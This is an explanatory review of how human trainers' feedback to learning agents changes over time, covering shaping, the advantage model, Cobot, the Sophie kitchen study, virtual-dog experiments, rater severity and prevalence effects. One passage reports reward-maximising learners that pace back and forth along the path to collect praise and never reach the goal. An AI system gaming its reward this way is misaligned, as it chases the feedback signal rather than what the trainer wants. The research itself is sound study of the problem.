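# Non-stationary human reward: how a trainer's feedback changes during training, and how to learn from it

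## What it means for a trainer's feedback to change

Learning from human feedback is a kind of machine learning in which a program or robot learns a task from a person's judgements of its behaviour. The person may press one button for good and another for bad, move a slider, say "yes" or "no", or pick the better of two behaviours. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot easily write a formula for it, and it requires little of them. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), which introduced an early system of this kind, required only that trainers could watch the agent, judge its behaviour and send a signal that a computer can turn into a number.

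Here, an agent is a program or robot that learns, and a trainer is a person whose feedback it learns from. People who score or compare a language model's answers are usually called raters, but they are also trainers in this sense.

Most algorithms that learn from rewards are designed for rewards that stay the same, as in a video game that gives the same points for the same move in the first hour and the hundredth. But a human trainer's feedback can change during training. A parent who claps at a child's first steps no longer claps when the child walks a year later. Trainers can change how they respond to an agent in much the same way, because they have come to expect more, are tired, or now want something else. Researchers call such feedback non-stationary. "Drift" means any change over time in how a trainer judges, whatever the cause.

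### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, describes a task as a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a robot at a doorway, the state might be its position, its speed and whether it is carrying a tray. The agent takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward R(s,a). Its policy π is its current way of acting, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The agent tries to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

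Actions often pay off late, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to what to do. Algorithms therefore work with two longer-run quantities. Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows its policy from the start, which makes it the average of the Q values, each weighted by how often the agent takes that action:

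V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is positive if it leads to a better result than the agent's average in that state, and negative if the result is worse. Because V is an average over the actions the agent's policy chooses, an action's advantage changes when the policy changes, even if the reward for the action stays the same.

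A stationary reward function specifies a fixed task, which is what makes the idea of a best policy well defined, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey of the ways people can guide learning agents. Feedback is stationary if the same state and action receive the same feedback on average whenever they occur. A trainer whose thumb slips one time in ten gives noisy feedback, but the feedback is still stationary if the thumb slips just as often in the last hour as in the first.

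A real trainer's feedback can depend on more than the state and the action. We can write the feedback function as H(s, a, π, c, t), where π is the agent's recent behavior, c is the trainer's condition (fresh, bored, distracted), and t is the time, which stands in for anything else that may have happened, such as the trainer changing their mind about the task. A fixed R(s, a) is the special case in which π, c and t make no difference. Zhang and colleagues call a model of feedback policy-independent if it leaves out π, and policy-dependent if feedback on an action varies with how the agent usually acts.

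A trainer's feedback depends on the policy as the trainer perceives it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that trainers cannot see the learner's policy directly and have to estimate it by watching. A trainer who has seen ten moves may well be judging the eleventh against habits the agent does not have.

### Successive approximations and the moving target

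The idea that a good teacher's standards should change comes from animal training and is older than any of these systems. A trainer can't reward a trick the animal has never performed, so the trainer rewards whatever comes closest and then gradually raises the standard. Psychologists call this shaping. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* gives the usual definition, the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response, and traces the term to B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". The procedure is older than the term, and Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, finds detailed studies of successive approximation in Skinner's 1938 book, although Skinner did not shape an animal's behaviour by hand until 1943.

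Pear and Legris later used a computer as the trainer. Their system tracked the position of a pigeon's head and reinforced successively closer approaches to an arbitrary sphere 3 centimetres across. All three birds in the study quickly learned to put their heads there. Under this method, a position that earns a reward early stops earning one as the bird gets closer. Shaping requires this change, so the feedback changed even though the computer did not tire and the target stayed the same.

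Knox and Stone applied the idea to people who train software. They argued in 2008 that a trainer's standard for a good action rises as the agent performs better, which makes human reward functions "moving targets". They based this on the definition of shaping and on earlier research with Cobot, a software agent that took feedback from the users of an online chat world. They concluded that the learner should update its model of the trainer bit by bit and give newer feedback more weight than older feedback, a practice known as recency weighting.

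A year later, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, illustrated the argument with a dog learning to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the owner rewards the dog for merely approaching the wall. Once it does that reliably, the owner rewards the approach less and gives larger rewards for touching the wall, then for touching it higher up. On this account, people reward improvement rather than absolute quality, which is also why they don't scold a bright ten-year-old for not knowing calculus or keep praising a school leaver for doing long division. The paper also notes that a Markov decision process has one reward function, so changing that function by definition creates a different process. A static Markov decision process therefore cannot represent a trainer whose standards rise.

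Knox and colleagues listed this claim among hypotheses they had not tested, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, repeated that they had not studied it experimentally. The reasoning was that animals learn well from successive approximations and teaching methods tend to fit learning methods, so people will probably teach that way. This is plausible, but what a skilled dog trainer does on purpose is weak evidence about how an untrained person gives feedback with two buttons. Later experiments, including one by MacGlashan and colleagues, showed that trainers can praise or blame the same step depending on how the learner behaved before.

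### An example with three actions

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a model of what such trainers report. A constructed example shows what follows if they are right. An agent in a single state chooses among three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The task ends after one choice, so these numbers are also the Q values, and they stay fixed as the agent learns. At the start of training, the agent takes the worst action 90 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each. Halfway through, it takes the middle action 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each. At the end, it takes the best action 90 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each.

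The agent's average result at each stage is:

- early: V = 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.75
- halfway: V = 0.10 × 0 + 0.80 × 5 + 0.10 × 10 = 5
- late: V = 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.90 × 10 = 9.25

A trainer who reports the advantage subtracts this average from the action's worth. The middle action therefore gets 5 − 0.75 = +4.25 early in training and 5 − 9.25 = −4.25 late in training.

| Stage | Policy (worst / middle / best) | V | Feedback on worst | Feedback on middle | Feedback on best |
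|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 / 5 / 5 % | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Halfway | 10 / 80 / 10 % | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Late | 5 / 5 / 90 % | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

The middle action is worth 5 points throughout, but the trainer first praises it, then is indifferent to it, and finally punishes it. Praise for the best action shrinks from 9.25 to 0.75. If the agent came to choose the best action every time, it would have nothing left to learn, V would be 10, and the praise would disappear.

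MacGlashan and colleagues make the argument for any three actions of unequal value, so the pattern does not depend on the numbers in the example. When the agent almost always takes the worst action, the middle action's advantage is close to its value minus the worst action's value, which is positive. Once the agent almost always takes the best action, the middle action's advantage is close to its value minus the best action's value, which is negative. The sign changes somewhere in between, which in the example happens when V passes 5.

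The order of the actions never changes in the table. The best action scores 5 points more than the middle one at every stage, because the trainer subtracts the same V from both. The order stays fixed partly because the task has only one step. In a longer task, Q depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the order can change too. For example, a shortcut across ice is a bad choice for a robot at first, but becomes a good one once the robot learns to keep its balance. A trainer who reported the advantage honestly would criticize the shortcut early in training and praise it later, while applying the same standards throughout. The table also assumes that the trainer knows both the values and the policy perfectly, which no real trainer does.

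### What can change in the feedback

A trainer's feedback can change in several ways, and they affect a learner differently. Suppose a trainer starts by scoring the three actions at their true worth, 0, 5 and 10, and gives feedback on every move.

| What changes | Scores for worst, middle and best afterwards |
|---|---|
| How often feedback comes | 0, 5, 10, but on one move in ten |
| The zero point | −5, 0, +5 |
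| The scale | 0, 1, 2 |
| The ranking | 0, 10, 5 |

The action the trainer thinks best changes only if the trainer's ranking of the actions changes. Knox and Stone used this in 2009 with an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Such an agent will behave as the trainer wishes as long as its predictions rank the actions as the trainer does, even if the predicted values are wrong. A pairwise comparison, in which the trainer says only which of two behaviours is better, records the order but not the zero point.

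The rate of feedback is the hardest of these to interpret because silence can mean different things. Knox and Stone designed their agent to learn nothing from missing feedback, since the trainer might not be paying attention or might have stopped because they were satisfied with the result. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Cederborg's team, which changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. A shift in the trainer's zero point can also look like a falling rate. If the trainer in the three-action example gives no feedback smaller than one point, then late in training the best action, which by then makes up nine moves out of ten, gets no feedback.

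### Why it changes

One cause, shown in the example, is that the trainer judges the agent relative to its current behaviour. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on how people and agents adapt to each other, connects this to prospect theory, a psychological theory that people feel outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they expected. When the agent improves, the trainer's expectations rise, and so does the reference point.

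Fatigue and habituation are a rival explanation for some of the same observations. If feedback becomes rarer over a session, the trainer may be satisfied with behaviour that has become routine, or may be tired. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which from falling feedback rates alone. Tiredness may also affect a trainer's standards differently from rising expectations. Knox and colleagues suggest that the set of policies a trainer accepts as good enough may grow when the trainer gets bored and shrink when the agent does better than expected.

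Trainers may also change their aims. A household that wanted its cleaning robot to be fast may want it to be quiet after a baby arrives. Here the trainer's ranking of behaviours itself changes, and the agent ought to follow the new ranking. Knox and Stone consider it a benefit of training by feedback that ordinary users can teach the behaviour they prefer and then change their minds.

The last cause is a change of trainers. When one group replaces another, the average feedback on an action can change even though every trainer is perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues describe research by Loftin's team which found that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others mostly punish mistakes, and some hardly respond at all. A trainer who only rewards gives +1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, while a trainer who only punishes gives 0 and −1. Replacing the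 first with the second lowers every score by one point, which looks the same as a single trainer whose zero point has moved.

So the kind of change doesn't reveal its cause, but what a learner should do depends on that cause. If the trainer's aims have changed, the learner should follow the new feedback and drop the old, but if the trainer is tired, the old feedback may be better to follow.

### What does not count as drift

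A trainer with a fixed standard will give different feedback over time if the agent starts doing different things. For example, a trainer who has always minded broken plates won't criticize a robot for breaking them until it learns to open the cupboard. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the cases change while the rule for judging them stays the same. The survey by Zhang and colleagues discusses it for robots that learn by copying a demonstrator, whose small errors carry them into situations the demonstrations never covered. The robot then needs demonstrations for those situations, even though the demonstrator's idea of the task hasn't changed.

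The three-action example shows how easily one can confuse a change in average feedback with a change in how the trainer scores actions. A trainer who always scores the actions 0, 5 and 10 gives an average of 0.75 points per move early in training, 5 halfway and 9.25 at the end, because the agent chooses better. A trainer who reports the advantage gives an average of exactly zero at every stage (early on, 0.90 × −0.75 + 0.05 × 4.25 + 0.05 × 9.25 = 0), even though the score for each action changes. Determining whether a trainer has drifted therefore requires comparing feedback for the same action in the same situation at two different times.

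Engineers can also change an agent's reward without any trainer changing their mind. Many systems use a reward model, a learned predictor of human feedback, to score behaviour when no person is watching. If engineers refit that model on more data, the agent may receive a new score for an old action. Researchers who write reward formulas by hand do something similar. According to Tsoi and colleagues, these researchers train an agent, compare the result with the behaviour they had in mind and then rewrite the formula, though what they had in mind may have stayed the same throughout. The opposite also happens when trainers raise their standards but nobody refits the reward model, so it keeps giving the old scores.

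## Experiments in which trainers' feedback changed

The first evidence that trainers' feedback changes came from counting how often they gave it. People rewarded an agent in a chat room less often as the months passed, while people rewarded an agent in a video game more often as the session went on. These counts can't show whether anyone had come to judge a particular action differently, so later experimenters kept the action the same and varied what the trainer had seen the learner do before.

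### Cobot and the users who fell silent

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program that learned from rewards given by users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990. Users talked, joked and acted out emotions there by typing commands. Cobot appeared as one more user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: staying silent, starting a topic in one of four ways, starting one of two versions of a word game called a roll call, commenting on the mood of the room, or introducing two users to each other. In a roll call, someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in.

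Anyone present could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command, and Cobot also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker signals. It kept a separate model of each user's preferences and combined the models of the users in the room, so that a few keen trainers would not decide all of its behavior. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions that users could reward or punish. Only 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, drew a reward or punishment, and the feedback came from 254 users.

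In most reinforcement learning, a rising average reward shows that the agent is learning, but Cobot's average reward fell. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account of the same experiment, gives two reasons to distrust average reward as a measure of learning. First, users' tastes drift. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. Second, once Cobot behaved as someone wished, that person no longer bothered to reward the right actions or punish the occasional mistake.

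The evidence that users fell silent is better than the evidence that they became bored. The evidence for silence comes mainly from two dedicated trainers, User M, who gave feedback on 594 actions, and User S, who gave it on 69. Cobot learned what both of them liked. Its policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99, and its policy for User S chose social commentary with probability 0.38. A random choice among the nine actions would give each a probability of 0.11. Yet both users gave less feedback as the experiment went on. Isbell and colleagues also plotted average feedback with the signs removed, so that a punishment counted as much as a reward, and this average fell too. If users had only switched from praise to blame, the signed average would have dropped while the unsigned one held steady. The researchers based their claim about boredom on their own experience as LambdaMOO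 users and conceded that boredom was difficult to quantify.

The fall in feedback across all users is harder to interpret than the fall for Users M and S. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. Many probably tried the new commands out of curiosity and then stopped, which would lower the total even if nobody's tastes changed. The records of Users M and S avoid that problem because each follows one person, but they cover only two people, both unusually enthusiastic.

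Some apparent changes in users' preferences could also be represented as stationary preferences if the state included enough information about the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had been several already, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot's state included recent roll calls, so it could represent this as a fixed preference for fresh roll calls over stale ones. Without that information, a learner would have received inconsistent feedback from User O on the same action, with nothing in the state to explain it. User P followed Cobot to its "home", a room where it was generally alone, and appeared to want different behaviour from it there.

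### A kitchen game in which feedback increased

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), expected people to get used to training and give less feedback over time. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick up objects, put them down and use one on another, giving about 10,000 possible states. Participants sent rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse, trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie then baked alone.

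Players gave feedback more often over the first three quarters of training, until many were giving close to one reward per action or more. The average over the whole session was 0.77. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method whose benefits often became visible only when she started again after a failure.

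Players could also give a second kind of reward by clicking on a particular object. Many tried it early but stopped after noticing, correctly, that it had no special effect, because the algorithm treated every reward as applying to the whole situation. Learning what Sophie responded to therefore led players to use one kind of feedback more and the other less, a pattern that neither tiredness nor satisfaction explains well.

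Fifteen of the 18 players gave object rewards to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which can't have been praise for anything Sophie had done. They were trying to tell her what to pick up next. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object she had last used. If such a player later stopped hinting and began to judge her actions, crediting each reward to the previous action would make the player's scoring appear to change, even though their standards had stayed the same.

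About 70 percent of the rewards given to Sophie were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so a high share of praise is poor evidence that an agent has learned to behave correctly.

The study was small, and a software error interrupted four players, so some analyses cover only 13 people. Thomaz and colleagues presented the rise as a trend in individual players' ratios and did not report a statistical test of it. Their setting also differed from Cobot's in ways that might explain the opposite result. Sophie's players had a definite task, a payment that depended on it and a single session to finish it, while Cobot's users were volunteers who could leave at any time during the five months.

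### Teaching compared with critiquing

If satisfied trainers fall silent, people who know they are teaching might stop once the agent is good enough. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents* (2012) with a Tetris-playing agent that used TAMER, Knox and Stone's system for learning from a trainer's button presses. They told 27 people that the agent was learning from their feedback. They told another 30 people that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent, although it was actually learning from their feedback too.

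The researchers divided training into nine stretches of 80 moves, each move being the placement of one piece. The tests found no difference in how often teachers and critics gave feedback, and the two groups' rates did not diverge over the nine stretches. Two predictions failed. Most of the researchers had expected teachers to cut back sharply once the agent played reasonably well, and another hunch was that teachers would pay closer attention and give more feedback than critics. Tests can fail to find a difference simply because there are too few participants, so Knox and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured the hypothesis that the roles make no difference by 4.67 to 1 for the frequency of feedback, and by 4.28 to 1 for how well the agents ended up playing.

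This is weaker evidence about changing feedback than it may seem, because Knox and colleagues reported tests for the effect of role, and for whether that effect varied over time, but no test for time itself. Their statistics do not establish whether trainers in either group gave less feedback towards the end. The experiment also can't rule out that trainers judge an agent relative to its usual behaviour, since both groups watched an agent improve and their expectations could have risen equally. It does count against the narrower idea that people gradually give less feedback because they know they are teaching.

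The instructions may have kept people from tapering their feedback. They asked people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and people responded to a large share of moves. For a second experiment, in which some agents played badly on purpose when feedback decreased, the researchers told people to reward or punish only if they felt it necessary. People then gave feedback less often, even in a group whose agent was almost the same as before. Changing a sentence in the instructions can apparently change how often people give feedback, so a drop that coincides with new instructions is weak evidence about the trainers.

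### Isolated steps and a dog that improves

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, studied how people score particular actions by having them train a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the house in the top right without entering the four garden tiles at the bottom right, so the correct route was up, up, right, right. After every step the trainer set a slider between −1 (a mild electric shock) and +1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at +0.5.

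In the first experiment, 39 people scored each of the 24 possible steps once. The steps came in random order, and each was presented as a different dog's, so no dog had a history. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found two common styles. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even one that led back the way the dog had come. Two trainers can thus score the same step with opposite signs before a learner's behaviour has influenced either of them.

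In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight game days. The researchers had scripted the dog to make many mistakes at first, improve over the first five days and be perfect on the sixth and seventh, whatever the trainers did. Rewards for correct steps fell by about 0.03 a day but were still around 0.65 on day 8. Ho and colleagues then ran a longer version with 41 new people, in which the dog was perfect for seven days in a row. Rewards fell by about 0.05 a day, to around 0.43 on day 12, slightly below ordinary praise.

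A trainer who reported the advantage would stop praising a dog that always takes the correct step. Real trainers praised it less but did not stop. Perhaps they still expected a few mistakes, which would make a correct step slightly better than average. But their ratings of the dog's ability, given after each day, closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the shorter version and 0.93 in the longer one. Expecting a few mistakes could also explain a small remaining reward better than one almost as large as ordinary praise.

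Trainers were less good at tracking changes in ability. For the 37 people in the shorter version, the 2015 paper gives a correlation of 0.85 between judged and actual improvement, but the 2019 paper gives 0.44. People who reward improvement have to notice it first, so the lower figure, if correct, would be a reason to expect their feedback to be noisy.

On the last or second-to-last day, the dog walked in a loop, going up twice and then right along the path, then down through the garden and back to the start. The trainers in the first experiment had scored the same six steps separately, so the totals can be roughly compared.

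| Trainers | What they had seen before | Total for the six steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 people | Single steps by different dogs | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| 37 people | One dog, perfect for the last two days | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| 41 people | One dog, perfect for the last seven days | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

Trainers gave less reward for the same loop the longer the dog had been doing well. We would expect this if they judged the dog against its record, giving less praise for correct steps and more blame for wrong ones. But the three groups took part in separate experiments, and the people with the best dog had also been training the longest. No group trained a dog that failed to improve over the same number of days, a comparison that would separate rising standards from boredom. The longer version could have helped, because its dog stopped changing while training continued,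 but Ho and colleagues fitted a single downward slope to the rewards from day 2 to day 12, which can't show whether the decline slowed once the dog had nothing left to learn.

A third set of experiments used learners that did respond to feedback. In three versions, with 180 people each, some learners treated a reward as a sign that the step was correct, while others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People taught the first kind successfully. The second kind learned to stay on the path, but often moved back and forth there to collect praise and never entered the house. Trainers could have stopped this by cutting the rewards for steps along the way, but Ho and colleagues found no sign that trainers cut them more for these learners than for the others. In the first version, the learners that could plan ahead, and so exploit the rewards best, even received slightly more. Sophie's players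 had stopped giving a kind of reward that had no effect, but these results suggest that a trainer's feedback may depend on the learner's history without correcting the learner's mistakes.

### The same step after three different histories

MacGlashan, Ho, Littman and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether feedback on an action depends on how the learner has behaved. They also used a virtual dog, and asked participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to train it to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with praise and treats on one side and scolding and a mild shock on the other. The slider started at zero each time, labelled "Do Nothing".

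The dog could behave in three ways. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, going left, then up, then to the goal. A good dog took the shortest permitted route. Before training began, the researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three behaviours.

Training consisted of three walks from the same starting tile, and the feedback had no effect on any of them. On the first two walks, one group saw a dog behave badly, a second saw middling behaviour and a third saw good behaviour. On the third walk, every dog's behaviour was middling, so the first group's dog appeared to have improved, the second group's to have stayed the same and the third group's to have become worse. The researchers then compared the groups' scores for the first step of the third walk, which was to the left.

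This design rules out several explanations that remain possible for Cobot and for Ho's improving dog. The state and the action were the same in all three groups. All participants had watched two earlier walks, so fatigue is unlikely to explain differences between the groups. If people scored the step by a fixed standard, the three groups should have given it about the same score.

They did not. The table sets the results beside what the advantage model predicts.

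| Behaviour on the first two walks | Advantage model | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog improved) | Positive | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Middling (the dog stayed the same) | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (the dog became worse) | Lowest of the three | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether the feedback in each group was positive or negative, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether scores fall on one side of zero more than chance would produce. The improving dog's scores were above zero (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05), and those of the steady dog (Z = −3.15, p < 0.01) and the worsening dog (Z = −2.33, p < 0.05) were below it. They also tested whether the groups differed from one another. An overall Kruskal–Wallis test found a difference (p < 0.01). Pairwise Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, found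 that the improving dog's scores differed from each of the other two groups' (p < 0.01), but the steady and worsening dogs' scores did not differ detectably from each other.

The difference between the groups is strong evidence that people score a detour more kindly after bad behaviour. The evidence that they go as far as praising it is weaker. For the improving dog, the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only departures in the direction they had predicted. That is legitimate for a planned prediction, but Z = 1.71 gives a p of about 0.04 on a one-sided test and about 0.09 on a two-sided one.

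The trainers in the improving group did not all praise it. Their scores had a median of 24 but a mean of only 9.8, so at least half were 24 or higher and the rest must have averaged below zero. Some trainers probably rewarded the dog for avoiding the green tiles while others punished it for heading the wrong way, much as Ho's trainers split into two styles.

### How far the result supports the advantage model

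The experiment refutes the assumption that feedback depends only on the state and the action, at least for people in this task. MacGlashan and colleagues also proposed that trainers report the advantage, and they built a learning algorithm, COACH, on that proposal. The scores are much weaker evidence for the proposal than they are against the assumption.

The steady dog had gone left at the start of both earlier walks, so going left was its usual behaviour and had an advantage of zero. People gave it the lowest average score of the three, −18.3, and the test against zero gave a stronger result than in either other group. If feedback tracked advantage, the dog that became worse should have received the lowest score, because going left departed from a better habit. Its average was instead 7.5 points higher than the steady dog's. That gap is small relative to the spread of the scores and may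 be due to chance, but the predicted gap in the other direction did not appear.

A mixture of two standards fits better. Trainers may give the detour a fixed score of about −18 because it is not the fastest route, and add a bonus when the dog does better than before. The steady dog would then get only the fixed score, and the improving dog would get a bonus of about 28 points. The same rule would take points from the worsening dog, but it lost none, so people may reward improvement more than they punish decline. This explanation is tentative because it was fitted after the fact to only three averages.

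Ho's longer experiment gives some independent support for the fixed part, although two researchers worked on both studies. The dog in that experiment took the correct step day after day and still earned about +0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. The steady dog here took the detour on every walk and earned the equivalent of −0.37 on that scale. Both steps had an advantage of zero, yet trainers praised one and scolded the other. Trainers seem to have kept an idea of the correct action that did not fully shift to match the learner's current behavior.

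The one prediction that the advantage model got right also has a problem. The advantage assumes that the learner follows its old policy afterwards, so a bad dog that steps left and then returns to walking through the green tiles has gained nothing from the step. The step deserves praise only if the trainer takes it as the start of a better route. So trainers who praised it were probably judging where they thought the dog was going, which a single step can't confirm.

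The participants' scores may also reflect how the dog was labelled. They were told that their dog was bad, middling or good before they saw it walk, and someone who has been told that a dog is bad may be lenient with it from the start. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the dog's past policy because the two always agreed.

Alternatively, trainers may have reacted to whether the dog had obeyed them. Most people would have scolded the bad dog on its first two walks, and on the third it seemed to have listened. People who scolded the steady dog for its detour saw it repeat the detour on the next two walks, which could explain why it received the harshest score. The worsening dog made its first mistake on the third walk. This would explain the order of the three averages, but feedback would then depend on the trainer's own earlier feedback as well as on the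 learner's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The scores from the first two walks would help test it, especially those from the steady group, who judged the same step three times, but the published comparison uses only the third walk.

Each participant also saw only one kind of history. Participants who saw different histories scored the same step differently. Because they were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to infer that a single trainer's feedback would change as a learner improved, but no participant was observed praising a step and later punishing it. A stronger test would follow the same trainers for longer, give some of them a false label for their dog, and let the dog respond to feedback in only some groups.

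## Finding out why feedback has changed

Suppose raters approved 70 percent of a language model's answers in spring but 60 percent in summer. The model may have become worse, or the raters may have become stricter. If the raters have changed, the remedy depends on why. The researchers in the dog experiments could separate some explanations because they scripted the dog's behavior. A team training a real system has to look for the patterns that each cause would produce in the scores, then test its guess by having people score old examples again.

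### Different raters or different rules

The simplest cause is that different people are doing the scoring. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews in 14 batches. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a second joined and began scoring about half of each batch. The second reviewer was much stricter, scoring 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first on the same batches. The raw scores stopped rising, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

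They describe each score as a sum:

score = θₜ + γᵣ + ε

Here θₜ is the agent's quality in week t, γᵣ is the severity of reviewer r (negative for a strict one), and ε is everything that varies from one recording to the next. If the strict reviewer reviews half of a batch, the batch average drops by about 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.4 standard deviations, which is enough to hide most of the improvement.

Zhang and Esposito could separate the two terms because the reviewers shared batches. Within a batch, both reviewers score the same agent, so a difference between their averages must come from the reviewers, as long as neither gets the harder recordings. The method also assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. If both had become stricter by the same amount, the scores would look the same as if the agent had become worse, because only the sum of θ and γ appears in them.

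Many teams now use a language model for some of their scoring, and replacing one model judge with another can cause a larger jump in scores than replacing a person. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model and human judges on several sets of student essays. The two trained people who scored each set differed in average severity by 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient of 11 model judges differed by 15 to 33 percent. The extremes of a group of 11 will naturally lie further apart than two people, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models. Teams often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but correlation doesn't measure severity, so a judge that ranks essays much as people do can still score all of them too low.

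The rules may also have changed. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends storing the current policy version with each score. If every rater's scores drop on the day a new guideline takes effect, the guideline is probably the cause. A drop that begins when a new rater joins should disappear when the team looks at each rater separately. These checks need only good records, so the team should do them before theorizing about the raters' psychology.

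### Standards that follow the recent mix

As an agent improves, its bad behaviour becomes rare, and rarity alone can change how people judge. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share was also half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 percent, where it stayed from dot 351 to the end. By then, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

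The effect was difficult to prevent. It appeared even when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. In another version, they asked some students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and gave others the same request plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The request alone did not reduce the effect. With both the request and the offer, the coefficient that measured the shift was about 30 percent smaller than for students who had received neither, but the shift remained. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

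In the study closest to rating a language model's answers, 84 students approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific experiments as if they sat on an ethics board. Other people had already rated how ethical each proposal was, so the researchers could compare decisions on equally ethical proposals seen early and late. For one group of students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent. Unlike the group that kept seeing the original mix, these students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching.

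Raters looking for bad answers may do the same as a model improves, rejecting borderline answers they used to approve. The approval rate would then understate the improvement. The people in these studies were not teaching anyone, so the effect does not depend on wanting a learner to improve, as a dog trainer does when asking for a higher jump.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes one explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the items. If 50 of every 100 answers are bad, an answer slightly better than those ranks 51st from the bottom, near the middle. If only 6 are bad, the same answer ranks seventh from the bottom and seems poor. The paper cites later work in which Levari widened the range of the rare category, so that borderline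 items kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. The change may also extend beyond how people use a word. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people who rated how similar colours were, without sorting them into categories, also gave different ratings when 90 percent of the colours came from one category.

Other experiments found the opposite shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent and told people after each answer whether it was right. The 51 people in the analysis then called fewer dots blue. When the same people received no correction, they called more dots blue, as Levari's students had. According to the researchers, people without correction notice how often they answer "no" and compensate, whereas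 people who hear about their mistakes learn that most are false alarms. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that the concept did not widen in people who had done the corrected task first. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with pictures of skin lesions, the widening without correction was not statistically significant.

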